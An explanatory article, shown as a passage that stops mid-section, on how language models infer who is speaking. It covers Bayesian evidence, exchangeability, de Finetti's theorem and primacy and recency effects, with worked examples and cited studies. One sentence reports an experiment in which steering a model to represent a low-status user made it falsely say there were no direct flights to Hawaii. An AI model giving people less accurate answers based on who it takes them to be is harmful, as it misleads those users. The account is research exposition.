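# Order, primacy and recency effects in language models' inference about who is speaking

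## How a language model infers who is speaking

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To do this well, the model needs some estimate of who is producing the text, such as a nurse, a schoolchild, a character in a novel or a chatbot, and this estimate changes as more text comes in. An order effect is a difference in the estimate caused by the order of the remarks rather than by the remarks themselves. It is called a primacy effect if earlier remarks count for more because of their position, and a recency effect if later ones do.

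### Prediction and authorship

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token given the tokens so far. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

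A language model is trained without labels for who wrote each text, but inferring what kind of person is writing helps it predict what comes next. Suppose two texts describe the same evening in an emergency department. One opens with "Pt c/o SOB since 2200, sats 91 on RA" (the patient complains of shortness of breath, and blood oxygen is 91% on room air). The other opens with "I couldn't catch my breath last night so my wife drove me in." If the next sentence begins with "Chest", then "Chest clear, started nebs" is a likely continuation of the first text and "Chest felt like someone was sitting on it" is an unlikely one. For the second text, the reverse is true. The events are the same, so the difference comes from whether a clinician or a patient is writing. A model that has inferred which one it is will also predict later sentences better. "A clinician" and "a patient" are speaker hypotheses,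 which are candidate answers to what sort of person or character is producing the text.

Andreas built a toy example of a language model inferring who is speaking. An imaginary encyclopedia has A-type authors, who believe one set of propositions, B-type authors, who believe a different set, and O-type authors, who believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who lists ten propositions drawn at random from their beliefs. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles with no author labels. A simple classifier fitted to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. Setting the network's starting state to the A-type average made it produce A-type propositions 89% of the time, so the internal record of the author also influenced the network's output.

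That 98% is probably close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose each token is one proposition, and the two belief sets are equally large and don't overlap. An O-type author will then draw all five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen, and even a perfect reasoner will guess wrong in those cases. Since O-types write a third of the articles, the perfect reasoner is right 47 times in 48, or about 98% of the time. The order of propositions within an article is random here, so it is not evidence of who wrote it.

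Real text is messier, but it provides similar evidence. Andreas reviews an experiment on questions where the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts had any information about the test questions. The Professor Smith prompt included an explicit statement that its author wanted to be truthful, so some of the gain may be closer to instruction-following than to inference. The drop with the conspiracy prompt is harder to explain that way.

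### Weighing the evidence

A hypothesis about who is speaking has a prior, its probability before any evidence from the conversation, and a posterior, its probability afterwards. An utterance changes the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the utterance is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Some invented numbers will help. Say that patients' stories about breathlessness outnumber clinicians' notes twenty to one in the text a model trained on, so the prior odds on "clinician" are 1 to 20. If "sats" is forty times more probable from a clinician, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour. If "on RA" is ten times more probable from a clinician, they become 20 to 1. The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and it is usually easier to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses. For hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and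 utterances $u_1,\dots,u_n$:

$$\log\frac{P(H_1\mid u_1,\dots,u_n)}{P(H_2\mid u_1,\dots,u_n)}=\log\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(u_i\mid H_1)}{P(u_i\mid H_2)}$$

The left side is the posterior log-odds. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, and each utterance adds its own log-likelihood ratio. In base 10, the example gives −1.3 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 1.3, which is again odds of 20 to 1.

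The simple sum is valid only if the utterances are independent of each other once the speaker is fixed. The example does not quite meet this condition. A patient who writes "sats" may well be a retired nurse, who is quite likely to write "on RA" as well, so the second phrase should count for less than a factor of ten after the first. When the condition does hold, the total is the same whatever the order of the terms.

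### In-context learning as inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed that language models do something like this sum in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which text in the prompt changes a model's predictions without changing its weights. For example, if a prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The first two lines are demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt. This ability was puzzling because nobody had trained GPT-3 to learn from lists like this.

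Xie and colleagues suggested that every training document has a latent concept, a hidden property that governs its structure. Biographies, for example, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model has to infer the concept to predict the rest of a document. Given a prompt with demonstrations, it infers the concept they share. Its prediction is an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by that concept's posterior probability. As demonstrations accumulate, the log-likelihood ratio of each wrong concept against the right one falls roughly in proportion to their number, so the weight on the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially until the right one determines the prediction. An author's identity is one kind of latent concept, so the account bears on how a model infers who is speaking.

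The proof assumes a simplified world in which hidden Markov models, a kind of simple random generator, produce all the documents. It also requires the signal inside each demonstration to outweigh the noise from unnatural jumps between demonstrations, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which no normal biography would contain. The experiments also used an artificial dataset. Networks trained on documents from five concepts learned in context, but a network trained on one concept did not. In-context learning also failed when the prompts were built from concepts absent from training.

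Evidence for the Bayesian account from large models is mixed. A Stanford blog post on the theory describes tests on 12 models in which random answers in the demonstrations hurt performance only slightly. This fits the idea that demonstrations mainly help a model locate a task it already knows, because their format and subject still identify the task. But the post also describes GPT-3 doing almost perfectly on an unnatural task, matching sports to animals, that is very unlikely to have been in its training data. The theory can explain this if concepts can combine, but it then predicts less. The later paper *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model settles on the single most probable concept instead of averaging over concepts, and switches suddenly from one to another. The Bayesian account is therefore more useful as a standard to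 measure models against than as a description of how they work.

### From a conversation to a string of tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have no component designed to add up log-odds. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every token's vector takes in information from other tokens. For each token, the network scores how relevant the other tokens are, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes in the weighted average of their information.

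A causal mask sets the weight on all later tokens to zero, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two remarks in a conversation are swapped, the network processes both differently, because only the later remark has the other as context. A weighted average over earlier tokens also keeps almost no record of their order, so engineers add positional encoding, a signal for where each token stands. One common method rotates parts of the vectors by an angle that grows with position, so that the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. If a transformer does reach the same conclusion when the evidence is reordered, it has learned to do so in training.

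A language model processes a chat as one long text. The software puts the system prompt first, with instructions that often assign the model a persona (a character with consistent traits, views and style). The turns follow, with special tokens marking where each begins and whose it is. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) lists five tokens between the user's turn and the reply in the format of Google's Gemma 3: an end-of-turn marker, a line break, a start-of-turn marker, the name of the role and another line break. The model produces the reply by continuing the text from there.

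After training on raw text, a model can continue either side of a dialogue and voice almost anyone. Developers then post-train it, adjusting the weights to make the assistant's turns helpful and accurate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, which the model voices by default.

### The user, the quoted author and the assistant

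Suppose a user pastes in an angry letter from their landlord and asks a chatbot for help with a reply. The conversation then has three speakers: the user, the landlord they are quoting, and the assistant character the model is about to voice. Researchers have studied all three, mostly in separate experiments.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known work on how a model infers who the user is. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. The probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98% accuracy. The researchers could also change the model's answers by altering its internal activity to represent a different user. For example, the model originally offered direct and connecting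 flights when asked about transport to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same attributes with 92 to 98% accuracy from word and letter patterns alone, without a language model. GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself had role-played the users in this dataset to display each attribute, which made the attributes easy to detect from the wording. Garg concludes that the probe scores can't establish whether the model represents its user. The objection doesn't apply to the Hawaii result, which rests on changed answers, but that result leaves open how well the model infers such attributes unaided. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used human conversations from two datasets. When asked to guess users' demographics,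 the model Kimi mostly did no better than always guessing the most common group. Probes on two other models did beat that baseline in some later layers, with one exception. At most, I think these results show that the demographic signal in these models is present but weak.

Danilov and colleagues broke the internal activity of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, into thousands of features and compared three settings: the default assistant, an assigned role (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog) and a story with characters in it. At the three depths they examined, the default assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the assigned roles, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the story. Their filters removed features that were equally active in all settings, which made some separation inevitable but doesn't explain why the roles shared so many more features with the assistant than the story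 did. The main findings also held on a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

*Slot Machines* (2026) found that when a user and an assistant took turns describing people, the model had no separate "user slot" or "assistant slot" for what each had contributed. Information from the user persisted further into later turns, however, so the source of a remark can affect how long it lasts.

Results on one of these targets therefore don't automatically apply to another. A model has little information about a new user, but post-training has given it a strong prior about the assistant. The landlord's letter also comes from outside the model, whereas the assistant's earlier turns are the model's own output, so an out-of-character reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. An experiment on how models weigh a quoted author's sentences gives at most a hint about persona drift,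 in which a model moves away from its assigned or default character during a conversation.

The propositions in Andreas's encyclopedia are drawn at random, so shuffling an article would not change an ideal reader's inference about its author. Xie and colleagues ran a small transformer on all 24 orders of the same four demonstrations from their artificial dataset, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orders. In conversation, the order of a person's remarks sometimes carries meaning. This raises the questions of whether reordering the same utterances should change the model's inference about the speaker, and whether it does.

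## Exchangeability and what coherent updating requires

A coherent reader should draw the same conclusion about a speaker from the same remarks in any order, provided that each possible speaker was as likely to make them in one order as in another. The exact statistical version of this condition is called exchangeability and dates from the 1920s.

### Exchangeability

Write $U_1$ for the first utterance, $U_2$ for the second, and so on. The sequence is exchangeable if, for every length $n$ and every permutation $\sigma$ (a reshuffling of the numbers 1 to $n$),

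$$P(U_1=u_1,\dots,U_n=u_n)=P(U_1=u_{\sigma(1)},\dots,U_n=u_{\sigma(n)})$$

If remarks are exchangeable, any series of them has the same probability as every reshuffling of it. One critic's undated restaurant reviews are close to exchangeable, since there is no particular reason for the harsh ones to come first. The words within a review are not exchangeable, so Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, apply the idea to whole documents or question-and-answer pairs rather than to tokens.

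Exchangeable observations can depend on each other. The notebook page *Exchangeable Random Sequences* has an example that amounts to picking one of two coins at random and tossing it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the odds that it is the heads-biased coin are $3^{2h-n}$ to 1. Four heads and a tail give odds of 27 to 1, whether the tail came first or last. The tosses are still dependent, because each one is evidence about which coin was picked. The chance of heads on the second toss is 50% before anyone has seen the first, and 62.5% after the first lands heads. Similarly, a speaker's remarks are informative about later remarks because they are evidence about who is speaking.

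### De Finetti's theorem

In the coin example, a hidden coin makes the tosses exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved a converse, that exchangeable observations can always be treated as coming from a hidden source. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, trace the definition of exchangeability to a 1924 talk by Jules Haag, who gave an incomplete proof of the result for yes-or-no events. De Finetti reached the result independently and proved it rigorously. His 1937 essay *La prévision* has a version for observations of any numerical value.

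The theorem applies to a sequence that could continue forever and stay exchangeable. For any such sequence there is a hidden quantity $\theta$, with a prior distribution $\pi$, such that

$$P(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n}P(u_i\mid\theta)\,d\pi(\theta)$$

The integral is an average over the possible values of $\theta$, weighted by the prior. The product inside it means that, for any given $\theta$, the utterances are independent draws from one distribution. If $\theta$ is the speaker, the formula describes one unchanging speaker who makes each remark without regard to the earlier ones. Someone whose expectations are exchangeable predicts exactly as if there were such a speaker, even if they have never thought about one.

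This "speaker" represents only what a person would say, though. Ye and Namkoong point out that $\theta$ is entirely a function of the infinite sequence of observations. Two people who would make the same remarks in the same proportions forever therefore count as one speaker, however different their motives.

The theorem can fail for a finite sequence. Suppose someone will make exactly two remarks, one praising and one complaining, and a coin flip decides which comes first. The two orders are equally likely, so the remarks are exchangeable. But a speaker who makes independent remarks, each praising with fixed probability $\theta$, could not produce this pattern. Such a speaker would praise twice with probability $\theta^2$, which is zero only if $\theta$ is zero, and then the speaker would never praise.

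De Finetti's theorem assumes an infinite sequence of observations, but it holds approximately for finite ones. Diaconis and Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that the first $k$ of $n$ exchangeable observations are close to a mixture of the kind de Finetti described when $n$ is much larger than $k$. If each observation can take $c$ values, the distance is at most $2ck/n$. For ten remarks from a possible thousand, each either polite or rude, the bound is 0.04, so no event's probability is off by more than four percentage points. If each observation can take unlimited values, the bound is $k(k-1)/n$, and ten remarks need a possible 9,000 to get within 0.01. Here $n$ is the number of remarks the speaker could have made in the same way, which for most speakers has no obvious limit.

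### Four utterances in any order

Take two hypotheses about who is talking, speaker A and speaker B, with prior odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 0.2 for A. Four utterances come in, with likelihood ratios of 4, 3, 1/2 and 2 for A over B. If the utterances are independent once the speaker is fixed, the posterior odds are

$$\frac{1}{4}\times 4\times 3\times\frac{1}{2}\times 2=3$$

That is 3 to 1 for A, or a probability of 0.75. In base-10 log-odds, the sum is −0.60 + 0.60 + 0.48 − 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.48. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so all 24 orders of the utterances end at 0.75. The probabilities along the way do differ:

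| Order of the likelihood ratios | After one | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1/2, 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2, 1/2, 3, 4 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

An experiment on order has to compare the conclusions readers reach from the same complete set of utterances. After only three utterances, readers given different orderings could have very different opinions of the speaker, but that isn't an order effect, because they have seen different evidence.

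Order-invariance doesn't require conditional independence, though independence makes the arithmetic easy. In the emergency-department example, "on RA" is weaker evidence of a clinician when it follows "sats", and vice versa. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives the probability of both phrases from a clinician divided by the probability of both from a patient. This product doesn't depend on which phrase comes first, as long as clinicians are equally likely to use the phrases in either order, and so are patients.

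The words "clinicians and patients are each" matter because it isn't enough for the utterances to be exchangeable on average over the speakers. Suppose two characters are equally common, and one always praises and then complains, while the other always complains and then praises. Averaged over both, the two orders are equally likely. But the order identifies the character with certainty, and a reader who ignored it would lose the only evidence available. Whether inference about the speaker should be order-invariant therefore depends on how likely each order is under each speaker hypothesis separately.

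### The martingale property

Exchangeability also restricts how predictions can change as a conversation continues. Suppose a model has read $n$ utterances, written $u_{1:n}$. Swapping the next two positions leaves all the joint probabilities unchanged, so a given remark $u$ is as likely to come next as to come one step later:

$$P(U_{n+1}=u\mid u_{1:n})=P(U_{n+2}=u\mid u_{1:n})$$

The model doesn't yet know the utterance in between, so the right side is an average over every remark $v$ that it might be:

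$$P(U_{n+1}=u\mid u_{1:n})=\sum_v P(U_{n+1}=v\mid u_{1:n})\,P(U_{n+2}=u\mid u_{1:n},\,U_{n+1}=v)$$

Under the martingale property, the current prediction equals the average of the predictions one expects to make after seeing more data. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) defines the property for any number of steps ahead.

The four-utterance example ended with a probability of 0.75 for speaker A. Suppose A jokes in 60% of remarks and B in 20%. The chance that the next remark is a joke is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. A joke would raise the probability of A to 0.9, and a remark without one would lower it to 0.6. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected probability of A after the next remark is 0.75, the same as the current one. The chance of a joke in the remark after that would likewise move to 0.56 or 0.44, which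 average 0.5.

If the average were 0.85 instead of 0.75, the reader would already expect to become more confident in A, and coherence would require moving to 0.85 now. Falck and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported their results and the company uses a language model to fill in the rest. The invented results add no information about the drug. If filling them in changes the forecast on average over many runs, the model is, in their words, "creating new knowledge" when there is none. They call this an introspective hallucination. A change in a single run does not violate coherence, because the invented results will sometimes look good or bad by chance.

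All exchangeable predictors have the martingale property, but so do some predictors whose forecasts depend on the order of observations. Consider a predictor that starts with a 50% chance that the next remark is a joke. After each remark, it forms a new forecast by giving 80% weight to its old forecast and 20% to what just happened. A joke followed by a plain remark takes its forecast to 60% and then to 48%, while the reverse order takes it to 40% and then to 52%, which is a recency effect. But its expected next forecast always equals its current one, so it passes every martingale test. Passing therefore doesn't rule out order effects, though failing is evidence against exchangeability. Falck and colleagues note that the martingale property does guarantee that future observations become approximately exchangeable as the observed sample grows.

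### What order-invariance leaves open

A learner can reach the same conclusion whatever the order of the utterances and still be wrong. The table shows five learners' results on the four utterances, assuming that the 1-to-4 prior and the likelihood ratios are correct for the population of speakers. A learner is calibrated if 20% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 20% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability.

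| Learner | Probability of speaker A | Same in every order? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Starts from prior odds of 4 to 1 | 0.98 | Yes | No |
| Gives each log-likelihood ratio half its weight | 0.46 | Yes | No |
| Ignores the utterances | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses only the last utterance | 0.11 to 0.50 | No | Yes |

Calibration and order-invariance are separate properties. The learner that uses only the last utterance is calibrated because it handles that one piece of evidence correctly, but its answer depends heavily on which utterance is last. The learner that starts from the wrong prior is order-invariant but miscalibrated.

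The half-weight learner has a fractional posterior, in which each likelihood is raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Falck and colleagues use fractional posteriors as a comparison for models that learn too slowly. After $n$ observations, such a learner is roughly as uncertain as an exact Bayesian after $\alpha n$. It discounts every utterance equally, regardless of position, so shuffling the utterances would never reveal the discounting.

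Slow learning can also come from the prior. *From exchangeability to rational belief* (Costa, 2025) gives an example with seven successes in ten trials. A uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally plausible, leads to a Beta(8, 4) posterior with a mean of 0.67. A Beta(50, 50) prior, which is tightly concentrated around one half, leads to a posterior mean of 0.52. Both results come from exact Bayesian updating with exchangeable expectations, and the order of the trials cannot show which prior was better.

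Unlike this stubborn Bayesian, the half-weight learner violates the martingale property, though only slightly. Starting at 0.75 in the joke example, it would go to 0.84 after a joke and to 0.68 after a plain remark, for an average of 0.76 rather than 0.75. The full sequence of its predictions is therefore not exchangeable, even though its conclusion never depends on the order of past evidence. Exchangeability covers predictions of future utterances as well as the treatment of past ones, and a test that only shuffles the prompt checks only the treatment of past ones. Order-invariant conclusions are necessary but not sufficient for exact Bayesian updating on exchangeable evidence.

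### Several speakers

Full exchangeability is an unreasonable assumption for a chat between a user and an assistant. What we can infer about the user from "I've been dizzy since Tuesday" depends on which of them wrote it. De Finetti proposed a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, at a conference in Geneva in 1937. Cifarelli and Regazzini describe it as applying to several sequences of events whose joint probability stays the same when each sequence is shuffled separately. In a conversation, this means that one can swap two of the user's remarks, or two of the assistant's, but not a user remark with an assistant remark.

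The corresponding version of the theorem has a hidden quantity for each speaker. For utterances $u_i$ from the user and $v_j$ from the assistant,

$$P(u_1,\dots,u_m,v_1,\dots,v_n)=\int\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(u_i\mid\theta_U)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(v_j\mid\theta_A)\,d\pi(\theta_U,\theta_A)$$

The two speakers share a joint prior, so evidence about one can still be evidence about the other. If rude users tend to get curt assistants in the training text, then a rude remark from the user makes a curt assistant more probable. Leonetti (2016) also gives a representation for finite sequences, but its weights on the hidden quantities may be negative, so they can't always be the probabilities of actual speakers.

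Even partial exchangeability is an idealisation for dialogue, because answers depend on questions. Shuffling the user's questions while leaving the answers in place produces nonsense. Treating each question and its answer as a single unit avoids this, but it no longer separates the two speakers.

Some people doubt that exchangeability is a sensible ideal. Costa defends it as a default for situations in which order has no meaning, but adds that timing and causal links often break the symmetry in natural settings. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that rational expectations about a sequence of events should be exchangeable at all. The ideal does give odd results in extreme cases. If a speaker alternates strictly between praise and complaint for a hundred remarks, an exchangeable predictor with a uniform prior still gives praise a 50% chance on the next one. Schwarz notes that the usual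 reply, from the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey, is to adopt weaker conditions such as partial exchangeability. In a broader modern use of that term, reordering the transitions, such as those from praise to complaint and back, must leave the probabilities unchanged. A predictor that meets this condition could learn the alternation.

### Sequence models as Bayesian reasoners

Ye and Namkoong argue that a language model with exchangeable predictions is doing Bayesian inference, whatever is happening inside it, because exchangeable predictions always have the form of Bayesian inference. A sequence model gives a probability for each next observation, and multiplying these gives a probability for any whole sequence. If these sequence probabilities are infinitely exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem implies that there is a hidden quantity and a prior over it such that the model's next-step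 predictions exactly match those of a Bayesian with that prior. Ye and Namkoong call this observation "tautological" and credit it to de Finetti. The review *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) likewise describes building Bayesian models from predictions as a long tradition in the field.

The argument is more general than that of Xie and colleagues, who had to assume hidden Markov models and a particular structure for documents. It also leads to a practical method for separating two sources of uncertainty. Suppose a model is given part of an interview with a psychiatric patient. Its uncertainty about the next answer comes partly from uncertainty about the patient's condition and partly from the ordinary variability of what people say. One can have the model generate a very long continuation of the interview and record the overall pattern of answers.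 Under exchangeability, that pattern is a random draw from the model's posterior over the patient's condition. Repeating this many times shows how uncertain the model is about the condition itself.

The argument depends on the model being exchangeable. Ye and Namkoong acknowledge that transformers with positional encoding are not naturally order-invariant, so they tried to make small networks exchangeable on artificial regression problems. They tested shuffling the training data, adding a penalty for violating the martingale property, and changing the attention mask. Changing the mask worked best, and gave much better estimates of the posterior with 41 times fewer parameters. These were simple numerical tasks with a known right answer, and they describe their contribution as conceptual rather than practical.

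The theorem also guarantees only that some prior exists, and that prior could be terrible. Ye and Namkoong argue that training a model to predict sequences amounts to fitting the prior to data. They also show that, for an exchangeable model with a finite number of hidden parameters, a poor prior does limited harm in the long run. As long as the prior gives some weight to the hypothesis closest to the truth, the total extra prediction error compared with that hypothesis grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. This result is much more reassuring for a speaker who talks for a very long time than for a new user who has sent three messages.

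Falck and colleagues use the same theorem in the other direction. If a model's predictions on independent, identically distributed data violate the martingale property, those predictions can't be exchangeable, so the model can't be doing exact Bayesian inference on that data. In experiments, they found such violations in several large language models.

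## When the order of a conversation is itself evidence

Falck and colleagues tested models on data in which order carries no information, but in most conversations it does. Many hypotheses about who is speaking make one order of the remarks more probable than another, so a reader who changes their mind when the remarks are reordered may be reasoning correctly. An order effect alone therefore doesn't show that a language model is incoherent.

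The step that needs defending is the claim about ordinary talk, and some cases support it better than others.

### Five hard cases

Some replies make sense only after their questions. "Never" suggests one sort of person after "How often do you drink?" and another after "How often do you exercise?" In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (2019), Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues disrupted dialogues from four datasets in ten ways, including reordering the utterances, and found that these changes rarely affected the neural systems of the time. They treated this as a defect. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) found that training on shuffled dialogues reduced performance by at most 2%, and again concluded that the models made poor use of dialogue structure. A model can be insensitive to order just because it isn't following the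 conversation.

"I was joking" also depends on what precedes it. After "I could strangle my landlord", it makes a violent speaker less probable. Before that remark, it has nothing to retract. (Even in the right place it needn't cancel the remark completely, since people who mean a threat also claim to have been joking.)

A defender of exchangeability could reply that experimenters should move a threat and its retraction as one unit, like a question and its answer, and that these units might still be exchangeable. This is a good reply to the first two cases.

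It works less well for a speaker who corrects an earlier statement, because the correction may come twenty messages later. If someone gives their age as 34 and later writes "sorry, I mistyped my age, it's 43", the reader should accept the later figure because it refers back to the earlier one. A reader who always believed the latest figure would make mistakes in other cases. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes "anti-update controls" for this problem, which are test items where a later mention has no authority and the earlier value should stand.

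Language models sometimes mishandle corrections because they are not sensitive enough to order. *Lost with a Map* (2026) used probes on 304 updates in 258 dialogues. Depending on the model, the probes recovered the old value from its original mention 87 to 90% of the time, and the new value from its own mention 89 to 94% of the time. The causal mask prevents the new value from overwriting the old one, so the model has to select between them, and it sometimes fails. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B followed revoked instructions in 11% of the turns after the change. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a similar failure in two Gemini models, which kept an interpretation that later dialogue had made obsolete.

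A change of user on a shared account breaks exchangeability more clearly. If a father asks about mortgage rates and his daughter then asks about fractions, the latest message is the best guide to who will read the reply. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants on two-turn dialogues, half of which had a new speaker in the second turn. A system that handled both conditions equally well would make half of its errors after a change of speaker. Three open models made 59 to 61% of their errors after a change, and Gemini-2.0-flash made 51%. The open models may have been too inclined to assume that the same person was still speaking, although poor voice recognition could produce the same pattern.

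The order of scenes in a story matters even when a single character speaks throughout, because the character can develop. Cowardice followed by courage suggests someone growing up, while the reverse order suggests someone losing their nerve. A reader who estimated only the character's average bravery could ignore the order, but that average is a poor guide to the next scene. Users develop too, and *STALE* (2026) defines a user's state as a hidden, evolving set of attributes, for which messages provide incomplete and noisy evidence.

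### A speaker who may change

A simple model shows how much recency is reasonable when the speaker may change. Suppose that either A or B is speaking, and that between one utterance and the next the speaker switches with probability $h$. Write $A_n$ for the hypothesis that A produced utterance $n$. Before the next utterance arrives, the reader has to allow for a switch:

$$P(A_{n+1}\mid u_{1:n})=(1-h)\,P(A_n\mid u_{1:n})+h\,\bigl(1-P(A_n\mid u_{1:n})\bigr)$$

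The new utterance then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, as usual.

In this example, $h=0.1$ and the prior is even between A and B. The first two utterances are each three times as probable from A as from B, and the last two are each three times as probable from B as from A.

| Utterance | Probability of A before it | Probability of A after it |
|---|---|---|
| Favours A by 3 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
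| Favours A by 3 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Favours B by 3 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Favours B by 3 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The final probability that A is now speaking is about 0.30, or about 0.70 if the order is reversed. When there is no chance of a switch ($h=0$), the four likelihood ratios cancel and the probability is 0.50 in both orders. The recency effect therefore comes entirely from the chance of a switch, and it results from exact Bayesian updating.

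The two orders are equally probable overall, but they lead to different answers because the first is more probable if B is speaking at the end, and the second if A is. Older evidence loses weight only when the question is about the present speaker. If asked who produced the *first* utterance, the same reader would give A a probability of 0.70 in the order shown in the table.

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, put this rule into log-odds form. If $L_{n-1}$ is the log-odds (in natural logarithms) after the previous utterance, the log-odds before the next one are

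$$\psi(L_{n-1},h)=L_{n-1}+\log\!\left(\frac{1-h}{h}+e^{-L_{n-1}}\right)-\log\!\left(\frac{1-h}{h}+e^{L_{n-1}}\right)$$

and the new log-likelihood ratio adds to this. When the reader is unsure, the formula is close to multiplying the old log-odds by $1-2h$, so $h=0.1$ gives a discount factor of about 0.8. When the reader is confident, the formula imposes a ceiling. With $h=0.1$, no amount of past evidence can make the odds on the next speaker better than 9 to 1. At $h=0.5$ the past is irrelevant.

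A constant discount factor on older evidence only approximates ideal inference. Researchers have fitted such factors to language models, but a value below 1 could mean either that the model loses old evidence or that it reasonably gives old evidence less weight because speakers may change.

People adjust their discounting to the rate of change. In one of Glaze and colleagues' experiments, participants saw a star on a screen and judged which of two triangles had produced it. Within each block of trials, the source switched with a fixed probability between 0.05 and 0.95, which nobody told the participants. For 43 of 48 people, a model that let the expected switching rate vary between blocks fitted better than one that held it constant. The fitted rates correlated with the true ones at 0.72, so the adjustment was imperfect.

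### When early remarks deserve more weight

Primacy can be rational too, even when the speaker doesn't change, but repetition alone doesn't justify it. A second mention of working nights adds little to the first, just as "on RA" added less after "sats", yet the conclusion is the same whichever comes first. An experimenter who saw a model's updates shrink over a conversation could easily mistake this redundancy for a primacy effect.

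To change the conclusion, the dependence has to run in one direction. A user writes the opening message before the assistant has replied, while later messages partly reflect what the assistant has said. Suppose that an utterance leans towards A's style 75% of the time if A is speaking freely and 25% of the time if B is. Suppose also that half of all later messages are mere reactions to the assistant, equally likely to lean either way. A later message then leans towards A's style 62.5% of the time from A and 37.5% from B, so its likelihood ratio is 5/3 instead of 3. Two A-like messages followed by two B-like ones give odds of

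$$3\times\frac{5}{3}\times\frac{3}{5}\times\frac{3}{5}=1.8$$

which is a probability of 0.64 for A. The reverse order gives 0.36. The first message counts for more because it is better evidence.

An opening statement of role can have a much larger effect. In the emergency-department example, the prior odds on a clinician were 1 to 20, and "sats" and "on RA" raised them to 20 to 1. If the user opens with "Everything below is dialogue for my hospital drama", those phrases are weak evidence about the user's own job, and the odds stay near 1 to 20. If the same sentence comes last, with nothing below it, the phrases still count in full and the odds are 20 to 1. This assumes that clinicians and patients are equally likely to write hospital dramas and to include those lines in them.

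Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, built a system that records a user's preferences and determines whether each new remark should change the record. The system accepted explicit, lasting reversals at once and waited for confirmation of tentative ones. It wrongly changed the record 20.9% of the time when a conversation opened with social pressure, compared with 11.6% when the user had established their preferences first. This difference isn't strictly an order effect, because the system had more evidence at the moment of pressure when the preferences came first. But it looks like a protective primacy effect, and it fits the idea that early evidence gives a reader something to weigh later remarks against.

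### Learning to detect a change

A transformer can in principle discard evidence from before a change, and small ones learn to. Dudley, Bi and colleagues studied a numerical task in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) in which the rule linking inputs to outputs changes once, at an unknown step. The ideal predictor considers every step at which the change could have happened, fits a rule to the data since that step, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the steps that better explain the data.

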